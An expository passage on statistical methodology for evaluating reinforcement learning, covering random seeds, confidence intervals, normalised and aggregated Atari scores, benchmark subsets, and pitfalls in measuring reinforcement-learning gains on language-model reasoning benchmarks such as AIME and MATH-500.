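Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, treat the comparison of two algorithms as a significance test. They explain how the number of seeds determines the chance of false positives and false negatives, for both the t-test and a test based on bootstrap confidence intervals. They warn that the real error rates can differ from the calculated ones when the data violate the test's assumptions. They published a further guide to significance tests in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues prefer confidence intervals to significance tests.

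Confidence intervals and significance tests use nearly the same calculations, since a 95% interval for a difference excludes zero when a matching test at the 5% level finds a significant difference. But a reader learns more from the interval. With five runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the corrected DrQ improved on DER's median by between 0.01 and 0.21. For SPR over DrQ, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.18. Only DrQ's gain over DER would be significant in a test, and a careless reader might conclude that SPR is no better than DrQ. The intervals show that both gains could easily be 0.1, and that five runs are too few to tell whether SPR is better. Similarly, the difference between SPR and DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became so with more.

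Papers that compare two algorithms should report a confidence interval for the difference between their averages. Readers who see only separate intervals often treat any overlap as a sign of no difference, which is too strict. If the two algorithms have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.8.

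Significance tests are still useful in planning. A power calculation needs a rule for what counts as success, and fixing that rule in advance stops researchers from interpreting any interval they get as a success. X's claim combines a test with an interval estimate by requiring the interval to lie above a stated margin and then reporting the interval. The laboratory also has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If it checked for significance after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%.

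Reporting intervals does not remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends either dividing the permitted error rate among the comparisons or controlling the expected share of discoveries that are false. X's claim needs no correction because it requires success on both tasks. It would need one if the laboratory accepted success on either task alone, because the laboratory would then have two chances to be wrong.

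### What fast simulators change

Simulators that run on a GPU make it practical to do more runs. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents must earn reward while keeping safety violations, such as collisions, below a limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report that its peak speeds are 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU and, by their estimate, would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

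One study measured how uncertainty shrinks with more runs by training eight algorithms on the easiest version of eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, half the width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The study concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and it reported results from ten seeds.

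That advice depends on the size of the difference under study. An interval of ± 22% is far too wide to separate two algorithms that differ by 10%, and each further halving of its width takes about four times as many runs. With ten seeds, the interval was about ± 5% on two navigation tasks but still about ± 30% on three harder ones, partly because some agents never learned a useful policy.

On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. The experimenters could not have detected this problem from those three scores alone. This is a weakness of the common plan to start with three seeds and add more only if their scores differ widely.

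Fast simulators do not help with physical robots. Much of their speed also comes from training one agent on thousands of copies of the environment, and X's claim limits each agent to one copy, so the laboratory could not speed up training that way. It could still use the same hardware to train many independent agents in parallel, each in its own copy, and make the 188 runs without changing what the experiment measures.

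## Combining scores from many environments

Algorithm X is tested on only two tasks, so its developers can report both results in full. Papers that use a larger suite, such as the 57 standard Atari games, usually reduce each algorithm's results to a single number. To calculate this number, researchers rescale the scores, summarise them and decide which games to include, and any of these choices can change which algorithm ranks first.

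### What a normalised score assumes

Averaging raw scores makes little sense, because each game counts points in its own way. In the sticky-action experiments of Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 3,123 points on Asterix, 1,431 on Seaquest and 31.6 on Freeway. Doubling the Freeway score would raise the average of the three by less than 1%. Researchers therefore rescale each game's score between two reference points:

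$$x = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores, which come from the 2015 DQN paper. A random player scores 210 on Asterix, 68.4 on Seaquest and 0 on Freeway, and the human scores 8,503, 42,055 and 29.6. On a scale where the random player is 0 and the human is 1, DQN scores 0.35, 0.03 and 1.07, so it is slightly better than the human on Freeway but only slightly better than random play on Seaquest.

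Human-normalised Atari scores use one person as the human reference, whom Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes as a professional games tester. Castro notes that these scores still refer to the tester from the DQN experiments. "Human-level" therefore means matching that tester's scores, which are far below the best human play. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put human world records for 58 games on the same scale. The records had a median of about 44 and a mean of 993, compared with 2 and 8 for the original Rainbow.

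They recommend normalising by the records instead. Agarwal and colleagues decided against this for their main results because agents normally play for 30 minutes and some record holders played for many hours. The choice of scale matters for claims about superhuman play, but a comparison of two algorithms can use either scale as long as it uses the same one for both.

Each common scale makes an assumption about what a score of 1 means:

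| Scale | A score of 1 means | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised | The tester's score | The tester was about equally good at every game |
| Record-normalised | The human world record | Record holders and agents played under similar conditions |
| Expert-normalised | The score of a strong algorithm | That algorithm does about equally well on every task |
| Baseline-normalised | The score of the algorithm under improvement | Doubling the baseline's score is equally valuable on every task |
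| Min-max | The highest possible score | Someone knows the highest score, and it is within reach |

Current papers mix these scales. *ANO* (2026) uses human scores for Atari and the scores of the algorithm TD3 for simulated robots. On Procgen, many papers divide by PPO's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that this gave a few games most of the influence on the mean, and they recommend min-max scores there instead.

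A reference score near zero distorts normalised scores on any scale. Bellemare and colleagues tried a random player as the only reference. On Freeway a random player scores almost nothing, so agents that scored 10 to 20 points had normalised scores in the thousands. On Asteroids no learning agent got above 1.

The choice of reference score can even decide which algorithm wins. Suppose algorithm X scores 4,000 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Walker2d, PPO scores 2,000 and 3,000, and a random policy scores 0 on both. Divided by PPO's scores, X's results are 2 and 0.33, and X wins with an average of 1.17 to PPO's 1. Divided by X's scores, PPO's results are 0.5 and 3, and PPO wins with an average of 1.75 to X's 1. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) notes that a geometric mean removes this flaw. But a single score of zero makes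 the geometric mean zero.

They also object that linear rescaling treats equal gains as equally hard, so that going from 0.8 to 0.89 counts as much as going from 0.9 to 0.99. Their alternative, the *performance percentile*, replaces a score with the share of a reference algorithm's runs that scored no higher. An improvement then counts according to the share of reference runs it overtakes, so a method that already beats every reference run gets no credit for improving further.

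In 2024, Jordan, White and colleagues ranked eight algorithms on the same runs, first with percentiles and then with ratios. One version of Q-learning fell from second to last, and a version of actor-critic rose from fifth to first.

### Six ways to summarise the scores

Let $x_{m,n}$ be the normalised score of run $n$ on task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, and let $\bar{x}_m$ be the average of the runs on task $m$. The two traditional summaries are

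$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar{x}_m, \qquad \text{median} = \text{the middle value of } \bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_M$$

with the median averaging the two middle values when $M$ is even. For the *interquartile mean* (IQM), the researcher sorts all $MN$ scores from lowest to highest, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th score in that order and $MN$ is divisible by 4,

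$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}$$

The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, usually 1, and lower is better. Scores above the target count as no shortfall:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} \max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\, 0)$$

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of method A beats a run of method B on a task picked at random:

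$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(A_m > B_m)$$

The researcher estimates $P(A_m > B_m)$ by comparing every run of A on task $m$ with every run of B on the same task and computing the share that A wins, counting a tie as half a win.

A *performance profile* is a curve rather than a number. For every threshold $\tau$ it gives the share of runs that score above it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

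where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

### A worked example

Two methods have one score on each of eight tasks, in the same task order:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 13 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The IQM of A is the average of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the IQM of B is the average of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The summaries come out as follows:

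| Summary | A | B | Better | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.99 | 0.50 | A | What is the average score if every point counts, however high the score already is? |
| Median | 0.35 | 0.45 | B | How well does the method do on a middling task? |
| IQM | 0.425 | 0.475 | B | How well does it do in the middle half of its runs? |
| Optimality gap | 0.54 | 0.50 | B | How far does it fall short of the target on average? |
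| Probability of improvement over the other method | 0.44 | 0.56 | B | On a random task, how likely is it to win? |

A leads on the mean because of task 8, which supplies 82% of its total. Without that task, B leads by 0.46 to 0.41. Whether the mean is misleading depends on what the 13 represents. It could just reflect a low human reference, as on Breakout, where the tester scored only 30.5 and a raw score of 376 would give a 13. If the scores were profits from eight investments, A would be the right choice.

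The probability of improvement is the only summary here that depends on which scores belong to the same task. If B's scores were assigned to the tasks in reverse order, each method would win four tasks and the probability would be 0.5, but every other number in the table would stay the same. The probability also doesn't account for the size of each win, so A's 13 against 0.8 on task 8 counts the same as its 0.9 against 0.6 on task 6.

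The profile shows where each method is stronger. All of B's scores exceed 0.25, but only half of A's do. The curves meet between 0.4 and 0.6, and then A's is higher, since a quarter of its scores exceed 1 and none of B's do. The plot also shows most of the other summaries. The median of all the runs is roughly the score at which the curve falls to one half. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean, and the area above it, up to a threshold of 1, is the optimality gap.

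### Failures on the hardest tasks

If B's two scores of 0.3 were zeros, the method would fail completely on a quarter of the tasks, but its IQM would still be 0.475 and its median would still be 0.45. The IQM would not change because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores.

The same can happen on a real suite. With ten runs on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k, the IQM drops the lowest 65 of 260 scores. An algorithm could therefore score zero in every run of its six worst games and have the same IQM as if it had done only moderately badly on them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM mainly because it needs fewer runs than the median and is less affected by extreme scores than the mean. They also point out that the median can be worse in this respect, since zeros on nearly half the tasks may not change it.

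Jordan, White and colleagues use the mean in their own work because someone who wants an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a summary that includes the lowest scores. The mean also includes the 13, but capping the scores limits its effect. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes the capped human-normalised score, which sets anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. A's capped mean is 0.46 and B's is 0.50. Replacing B's two lowest scores with zeros would reduce its capped mean to 0.425. With a target of 1 and no negative scores, the capped mean is 1 minus the optimality gap.

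Capped scores give no credit for progress beyond the target. If there is no natural target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets. To measure performance on the hardest tasks, they suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which is 0 for A and 0.3 for B.

When Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games at 200 million frames, the ranking also differed between the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. Two of the algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on James Bond, which inflated their means. A larger share of IQN's runs than Rainbow's scored above 2, but a smaller share passed lower thresholds. The newer algorithms usually improved on average, but seemed to do worse on games where agents still scored below the human tester.

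On Procgen, the estimated probability of improvement was only 40–50% for UCB-DrAC over PLR, and 50–70% for several other improvements that papers had claimed.

Since the summaries can disagree, researchers who calculate all of them have several chances to find one on which their method wins. The simplest protection is to name the main summary before running the experiments and report the others next to it, each with a bootstrap interval. *ANO* reports the mean, median and IQM together, which at least lets readers see when they disagree.

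### Weights that no algorithm can exploit

A plain average gives every task the same weight, so adding a task that resembles an existing one gives their shared skill extra weight. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how this can reverse a ranking, using three agents, here called D, E and F:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Near copy of task 3 | Average of four |
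|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| E | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| F | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

D is best on three tasks and worst on four, although the added task measures almost nothing new. The Atari suite contains similar overlaps. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) found that scores on Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with nearly the same rules, were more strongly correlated across algorithms than scores on any other pair of games.

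Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which sets the weights by solving a game between two imaginary players. One player picks agents to make the score as high as possible, and the other picks tasks to make it as low as possible. With $S_{ij}$ as the score of agent $i$ on task $j$, and $p$ and $q$ as the players' weights on agents and tasks, the solution is

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, q_j\, S_{ij}$$

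The resulting $q$ gives the task weights, and each agent's rating is its weighted average score. If several solutions exist, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

For the three tasks in the table, the solution puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. D and F then both score 85.06 and E scores 85.00. With any other weights, at least one agent would score higher than 85.06. Adding the near copy to the suite changes nothing because it gets no weight. An exact copy of task 3 would only share task 3's weight.

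The example also shows some problems with Nash averaging. Two of the four tasks have no influence, and D and F tie, as agents with positive weight in the solution always do. For methods A and B, all the weight falls on tasks 1 and 2, so B wins by 0.3 to 0 and the other six tasks have no effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because it can rest on a few tasks even when plenty of data are available, and because it offers no way to give important tasks more weight. Nash averaging also still needs normalised scores.

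Balduzzi and colleagues applied their method to published results for 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari environments. The human tied with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that programs had looked superhuman because the suite contains too many games that suit them. The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because any agent with positive weight in the solution, as the human had, ties for the top score. It does show that, under some weighting of the games, no program in the set beats the human.

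They acknowledge that their weights depend on which agents are in the data, that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights, and that the adversarial approach can be too harsh. Later work tries to make the approach more flexible. For example, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate set of comparisons between agents for each context, so the solution can differ between contexts.

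Jordan, Chandak and colleagues extended the game to the choice of reference algorithm, so that no algorithm can win through a convenient choice of tasks or denominator. They tested 11 algorithms on 15 small environments with 10,000 runs each, drawing hyperparameters at random for every run so that the scores reflected how hard each algorithm is to use. Two algorithms, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, clearly beat the rest, with scores of 0.46 and 0.44. Even with that much data, the intervals could not separate those two from each other, or any of the other nine from one another.

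This is partly because the researchers have to estimate the weights from the same noisy scores, which adds uncertainty. In the 2024 study, game-based weights gave intervals about a fifth wider than equal weights did at 100 runs. The method seems most useful when a large suite was assembled without much thought about overlap and researchers can do many runs. With five runs per task, removing obvious duplicates and keeping equal weights would probably work better.

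### Choosing the games

Leaving out a game also changes the weights, since it gives that game a weight of zero. Castro found that DQN and Rainbow could switch ranks. He summarized every subset of games the same way, with the IQM over five seeds per game, so the switch came from the choice of games.

Many researchers cannot run the whole suite. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 GPU-hours. Of 17 algorithms with full results on a public leaderboard, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. Other groups chose their own subsets of games, which makes their results hard to compare.

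Atari-5 is a set of five games chosen to predict an algorithm's median score on the full Atari suite. Aitchison and colleagues collected published scores for 62 algorithms and took logarithms so that very high scores would not dominate. They then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict the median for each possible set of five games. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, and its predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median. Predictions from the seven games in the first DQN paper, fitted in the same way, are off by about 39%.

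Aitchison and colleagues also aimed to preserve the ranking of algorithms, but they prove that no subset can do so perfectly, because two algorithms can score the same on the chosen games and differ on an omitted one. If no weight is negative, a weighted sum does guarantee that an algorithm that does at least as well as another on every game never gets a lower score. That guarantee rarely applies to real comparisons, because the better algorithm usually loses on some games.

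Atari-5 can reverse the order of closely ranked algorithms. On the full suite, IQN has a median of 237% of the tester's score and Rainbow has 227%, but the Atari-5 estimates are 225% for Rainbow and 215% for IQN. Aitchison and colleagues also used Atari-5 to recalculate the results of a paper that they had not used to build the subset. The estimates were 13–26% too low, and C51 and IQN changed places, although the paper's own algorithm still came second to Rainbow. Atari-5 is therefore reasonable for detecting large differences, but a gap of 5% could easily be an artefact of the subset.

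Atari-5 also has the limits of the median it predicts, and it predicts poorly on games where rewards are hard to find. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those games separately if they matter to the claim. They also advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores and provide a different set of games for tuning.

### One number or one result per game

Castro advises researchers to rely less on aggregate scores and to analyse each game separately. The effect of a hyperparameter, or of longer training, varies from game to game, so he doubts that researchers can learn much about how an algorithm works from an aggregate ranking. He would ask which games a method improves on, whether those games have anything in common, whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and whether it holds with different hyperparameters.

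Combining scores into a single number is useful partly because, as Agarwal and colleagues observe, a table of scores becomes overwhelming beyond a few tasks. On six robot-control tasks, they found that no algorithm consistently ranked above the others, which made comparison difficult without aggregation. A handful of runs per game also gives a more reliable confidence interval for a whole suite than for any one game. Looking at 26 games separately gives 26 chances to find an impressive gain by luck, so a pattern noticed in the per-game results is a hypothesis to test with new runs.

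The best way to report scores depends on what the reader has to decide. Someone who must pick one algorithm for many unfamiliar tasks, with no time to try several, needs an aggregate that includes the failures, such as the optimality gap or the mean of the lowest quarter. An engineer with one particular problem should look at the individual tasks most like it, because a high average over dissimilar games is little help. Researchers who want to improve an algorithm need the per-game learning curves, since an average cannot show which games went wrong. A reviewer checking a claim that A outperforms B needs the summary that the authors chose in advance, an interval for the difference, and a performance profile to see whether a few tasks account for the difference.

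A paper can serve all these readers by publishing the score of every run, because anyone can then calculate a different summary. The authors still have to choose which summary supports their main claim. If X's developers extended their test to twenty robot tasks, the IQM would be a poor choice, because an algorithm that never learned to walk on five of them could still score well. A robot has to work on its buyer's task, so the developers should set a target return for each task and report the optimality gap.

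## Evaluating reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, mostly on mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers a program can check. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). This training begins after the model has learned from a huge amount of text, so it can usually solve some of the questions already.

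A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and one complete answer is an episode. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a relative of PPO. One update works as follows:

1. Take a training question and have the model write several answers to it, for example eight.
2. Run a checker that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
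3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely, using PPO's clipping to limit the change.

The model learns nothing from a group of eight answers if all are right or all are wrong. When it solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, this is 99% if the model solves the question half the time, but only 8% if it solves it once in a hundred tries.

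Reinforcement learning most resembles supervised learning when it is applied to language models. MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, has an official training set and test set, so two methods can train on the same questions and be tested on the same unseen ones. The binomial formula for standard error works reasonably well for separate questions, though it fails for the steps of an Atari game. Even so, many published gains have shrunk or disappeared when researchers measured them again.

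### Thirty questions

A popular test is AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. A single question is worth 3.3 points. On 500 questions the standard error would be 2.2 points. Verma mentions a 36-question evaluation of his own that ranked his models differently once he expanded it to 500.

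Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Let $p_i$ be its chance of solving question $i$. If researchers put $n$ questions to the model $K$ times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right]$$

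More repeats shrink only the second part. The first part reflects which questions happened to be on the test.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, averages 28.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between repeats. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one attempt at the test. Averaging ten attempts reduces the standard error to 1.5 points for a claim about these 30 problems, but only to about 6.9 points for a claim about competition problems of this kind. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs.

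### How much scores move when nothing has been trained

The measurements of that small model come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine existing models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed only the conditions of the test. Two of these conditions, *temperature* and *top-p*, control how a model picks its next token. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and top-p restricts it to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability.

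| What changed | Range tried | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the test | 20 repeats | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Two packages | 4.5 points |

AMC 2023 is another competition test, with 40 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the seed effects as standard deviations, but a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the figure of 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst repeated runs. Scores also fell when long answers were cut off or when the prompt lacked the format that an instruction-trained model expects.

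They then tested published models again with the same software and hardware, averaging ten repeats on the AIME and AMC questions and three on larger sets. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1, after reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3, after reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
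| DeepScaleR, after reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, after reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not reproduce any of the 10 to 15% gains reported for Open-RS. Of the methods that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, they judged only DeepScaleR's improvement to be robust. Reinforcement learning did produce large gains on the plain versions of Qwen, the family of open models that most of these papers start from, but usually no more than Qwen's own instruction-trained versions had achieved. Open-Reasoner-Zero was an exception, scoring 83.9% on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH's test set, against 77.1% for the matching Qwen model.

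Hochlehnert and colleagues are perhaps slightly too harsh on some methods. They argue partly that the gains fall within the spread of the starting model's individual repeats, but an average of ten repeats varies much less than a single one. In a comparison of averages, STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. The gain falls to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, which seems likely overall, but individual cases are weak evidence because the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves fewer than three of the 2025 problems.

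They also conclude that supervised training generalises better. But the supervised models had learned from worked solutions written by stronger models, so they had information that the models trained with right-or-wrong rewards lacked.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend repeating small tests at least ten times and choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model. Researchers should choose these settings using questions outside the test, since picking the best settings on the test itself would inflate the score.

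### Baselines scored too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that many reported gains came from underestimating the starting model. For seven widely shared papers, they compared the scores reported before training with Qwen's official results or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines, and in several the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues attributed the low baselines to ill-fitting prompts, programs that extracted answers poorly, unsuitable temperatures and short limits on answer length.

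One of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trained on a single question. It reported a baseline of 36.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model, so a gain of nearly 16 points over the reported baseline was possible without training.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper's baseline was about 49%, so the model trained on random rewards scored about 70%, only about 6 points above the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the model before reinforcement learning.

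The true gain may not have been 6 points, because a better test might also have raised the trained model's score. Measuring the gain requires running both sets of weights through the same evaluation, but Chandak and colleagues worked only from published numbers. They asked researchers to release trained models and individual answers so that others could make the comparison. Their essay shows that the evidence for several gains was inadequate, but it does not show that the methods don't work.

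Shao's group answered some of these doubts in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This beat every other prompt they tried, including the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. The follow-up makes it less likely that the random-reward result depended on one unlucky prompt, but it also shows that changing the prompt can produce nearly the whole gain without any training.

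Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify habits the model already has. They had never presented random rewards as a good training method. One such habit, writing Python-like code without running it, rose from 65% of Qwen's answers to over 90%. The effect often did not appear in other model families. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could lower performance considerably as well as raise it. On a simple test problem, GRPO was biased towards choices the starting model already preferred, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, was not.

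### Reading the answer and letting the model finish

An *answer extractor* is the program that finds the final answer in the model's text. Many extractors look for a boxed answer, like those in mathematics textbooks. Training that teaches the model to box its answers can raise its score even if the answers are no better.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the reported gain from reinforcement learning comes from answer format by scoring the same stored answers twice. The first extractor came from public evaluation code, and the second accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. For one pair of models on 500 ARC-Challenge science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with the first extractor and 9.8 with the second. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics (ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro), 82% of the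 reported gain came from the format, or 77% when other language models read the answers instead.

This result doesn't hold on every test. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both the starting models and the trained ones already boxed nearly all their answers, so the extractors that read only the box agreed closely with Lyu's. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from the format. Misread answers are therefore a convincing explanation for some gains on multiple-choice tests, but the low MATH-500 baselines are probably due more to prompts and length limits.

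*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studied the effect of length limits on 20 released models that reason at length before answering. With 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change after training came from a change in how often the model finished within the limit. On problems where a trained model did better at the 4,000-token limit, the starting model's score rose from 44% to 80% when it had 64,000 tokens, compared with the trained model's 68% at 4,000. Reinforcement learning still helped when the starting model had enough room to finish. On physics problems, all 16 trained models compared under that condition were right more often than their starting models on the answers they finished. Yang recommends comparing the starting and trained models at or above the length limit used in training.

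A fair comparison also gives the trained model and the starting model the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues warn that some papers compare the trained model's best of several answers with the starting model's single answer. When they tested STILL-3 on AIME 2024, their result differed from the reported score of 39.33% by 7.87 points.

### Training on the test set

Suppose researchers have solved all these measurement problems. The training and test sets may still be too alike for the test to show much. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, tested this by deliberately cheating. They trained one model on the training set and another on the test set, then scored both on the test set. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

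$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test-trained}} - P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}}$$

where $P$ is the share of test questions a model answers correctly in one attempt. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. HeadQA consists of Spanish medical exam questions, and DeepScaler is a collection of about 40,000 competition problems.

| Test | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
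|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |

The gap on MATH was 35% with supervised training. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps for reinforcement learning with Llama-3-8B, with another algorithm and on three other question sets. They conclude that the benchmarks are redundant and that unseen questions are no longer a sufficient test of generalisation.

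The results have at least two other explanations. The first is that scores were already near their ceiling, which is plausible for GSM8K, where the model started near 90%, but not for DeepScaler, where more than half the questions remained unsolved. The second is a limit in the training method, which seems to be the case for DeepScaler. The model trained on the MATH test questions still got a quarter of them wrong, so it had not memorised the answers. GRPO gives a model no signal on a question it never solves, and Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. If the model solves a question once in a hundred tries, only about 5% of groups of five will contain a correct answer. Training on the test set is therefore a poor upper bound for what the benchmark could measure.

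The other explanation is that the model generalises. If training teaches it to work more carefully or to state its answer clearly, those habits should help equally on seen and unseen questions. A supervised learning researcher would normally welcome a model that did as well on new data as on its training data.

The evidence fits a mixture of these two explanations better than it fits the claim that the benchmarks are useless. Training on 10% of the MATH training set gave a score of 73.6%, almost the same as training on all of it, which suggests that the model was mostly learning to use abilities it already had. Researchers could test for redundancy by training on the test set for much longer, until the model memorised it, and checking whether equally long training on the training set still gave a similar test score.

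The confidence intervals in this study come from ten tests of each trained model, so they leave out differences between training runs. The HeadQA figures may also contain a mistake, because the scores given for the untrained models, 54.96% and 52.24%, are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for supervised models trained on the test set. The 23-point gain therefore needs checking.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on problems less like the training data. After training on 2,000 similar problems, a model gained 7.25 points on the most similar new problems but lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss was two questions. In another test they changed a mathematical rule, for example by putting subtraction before multiplication, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. They don't report how the model scored on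 the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so the test does not show whether the training caused the drop.

### Results that depend on what the model already knows

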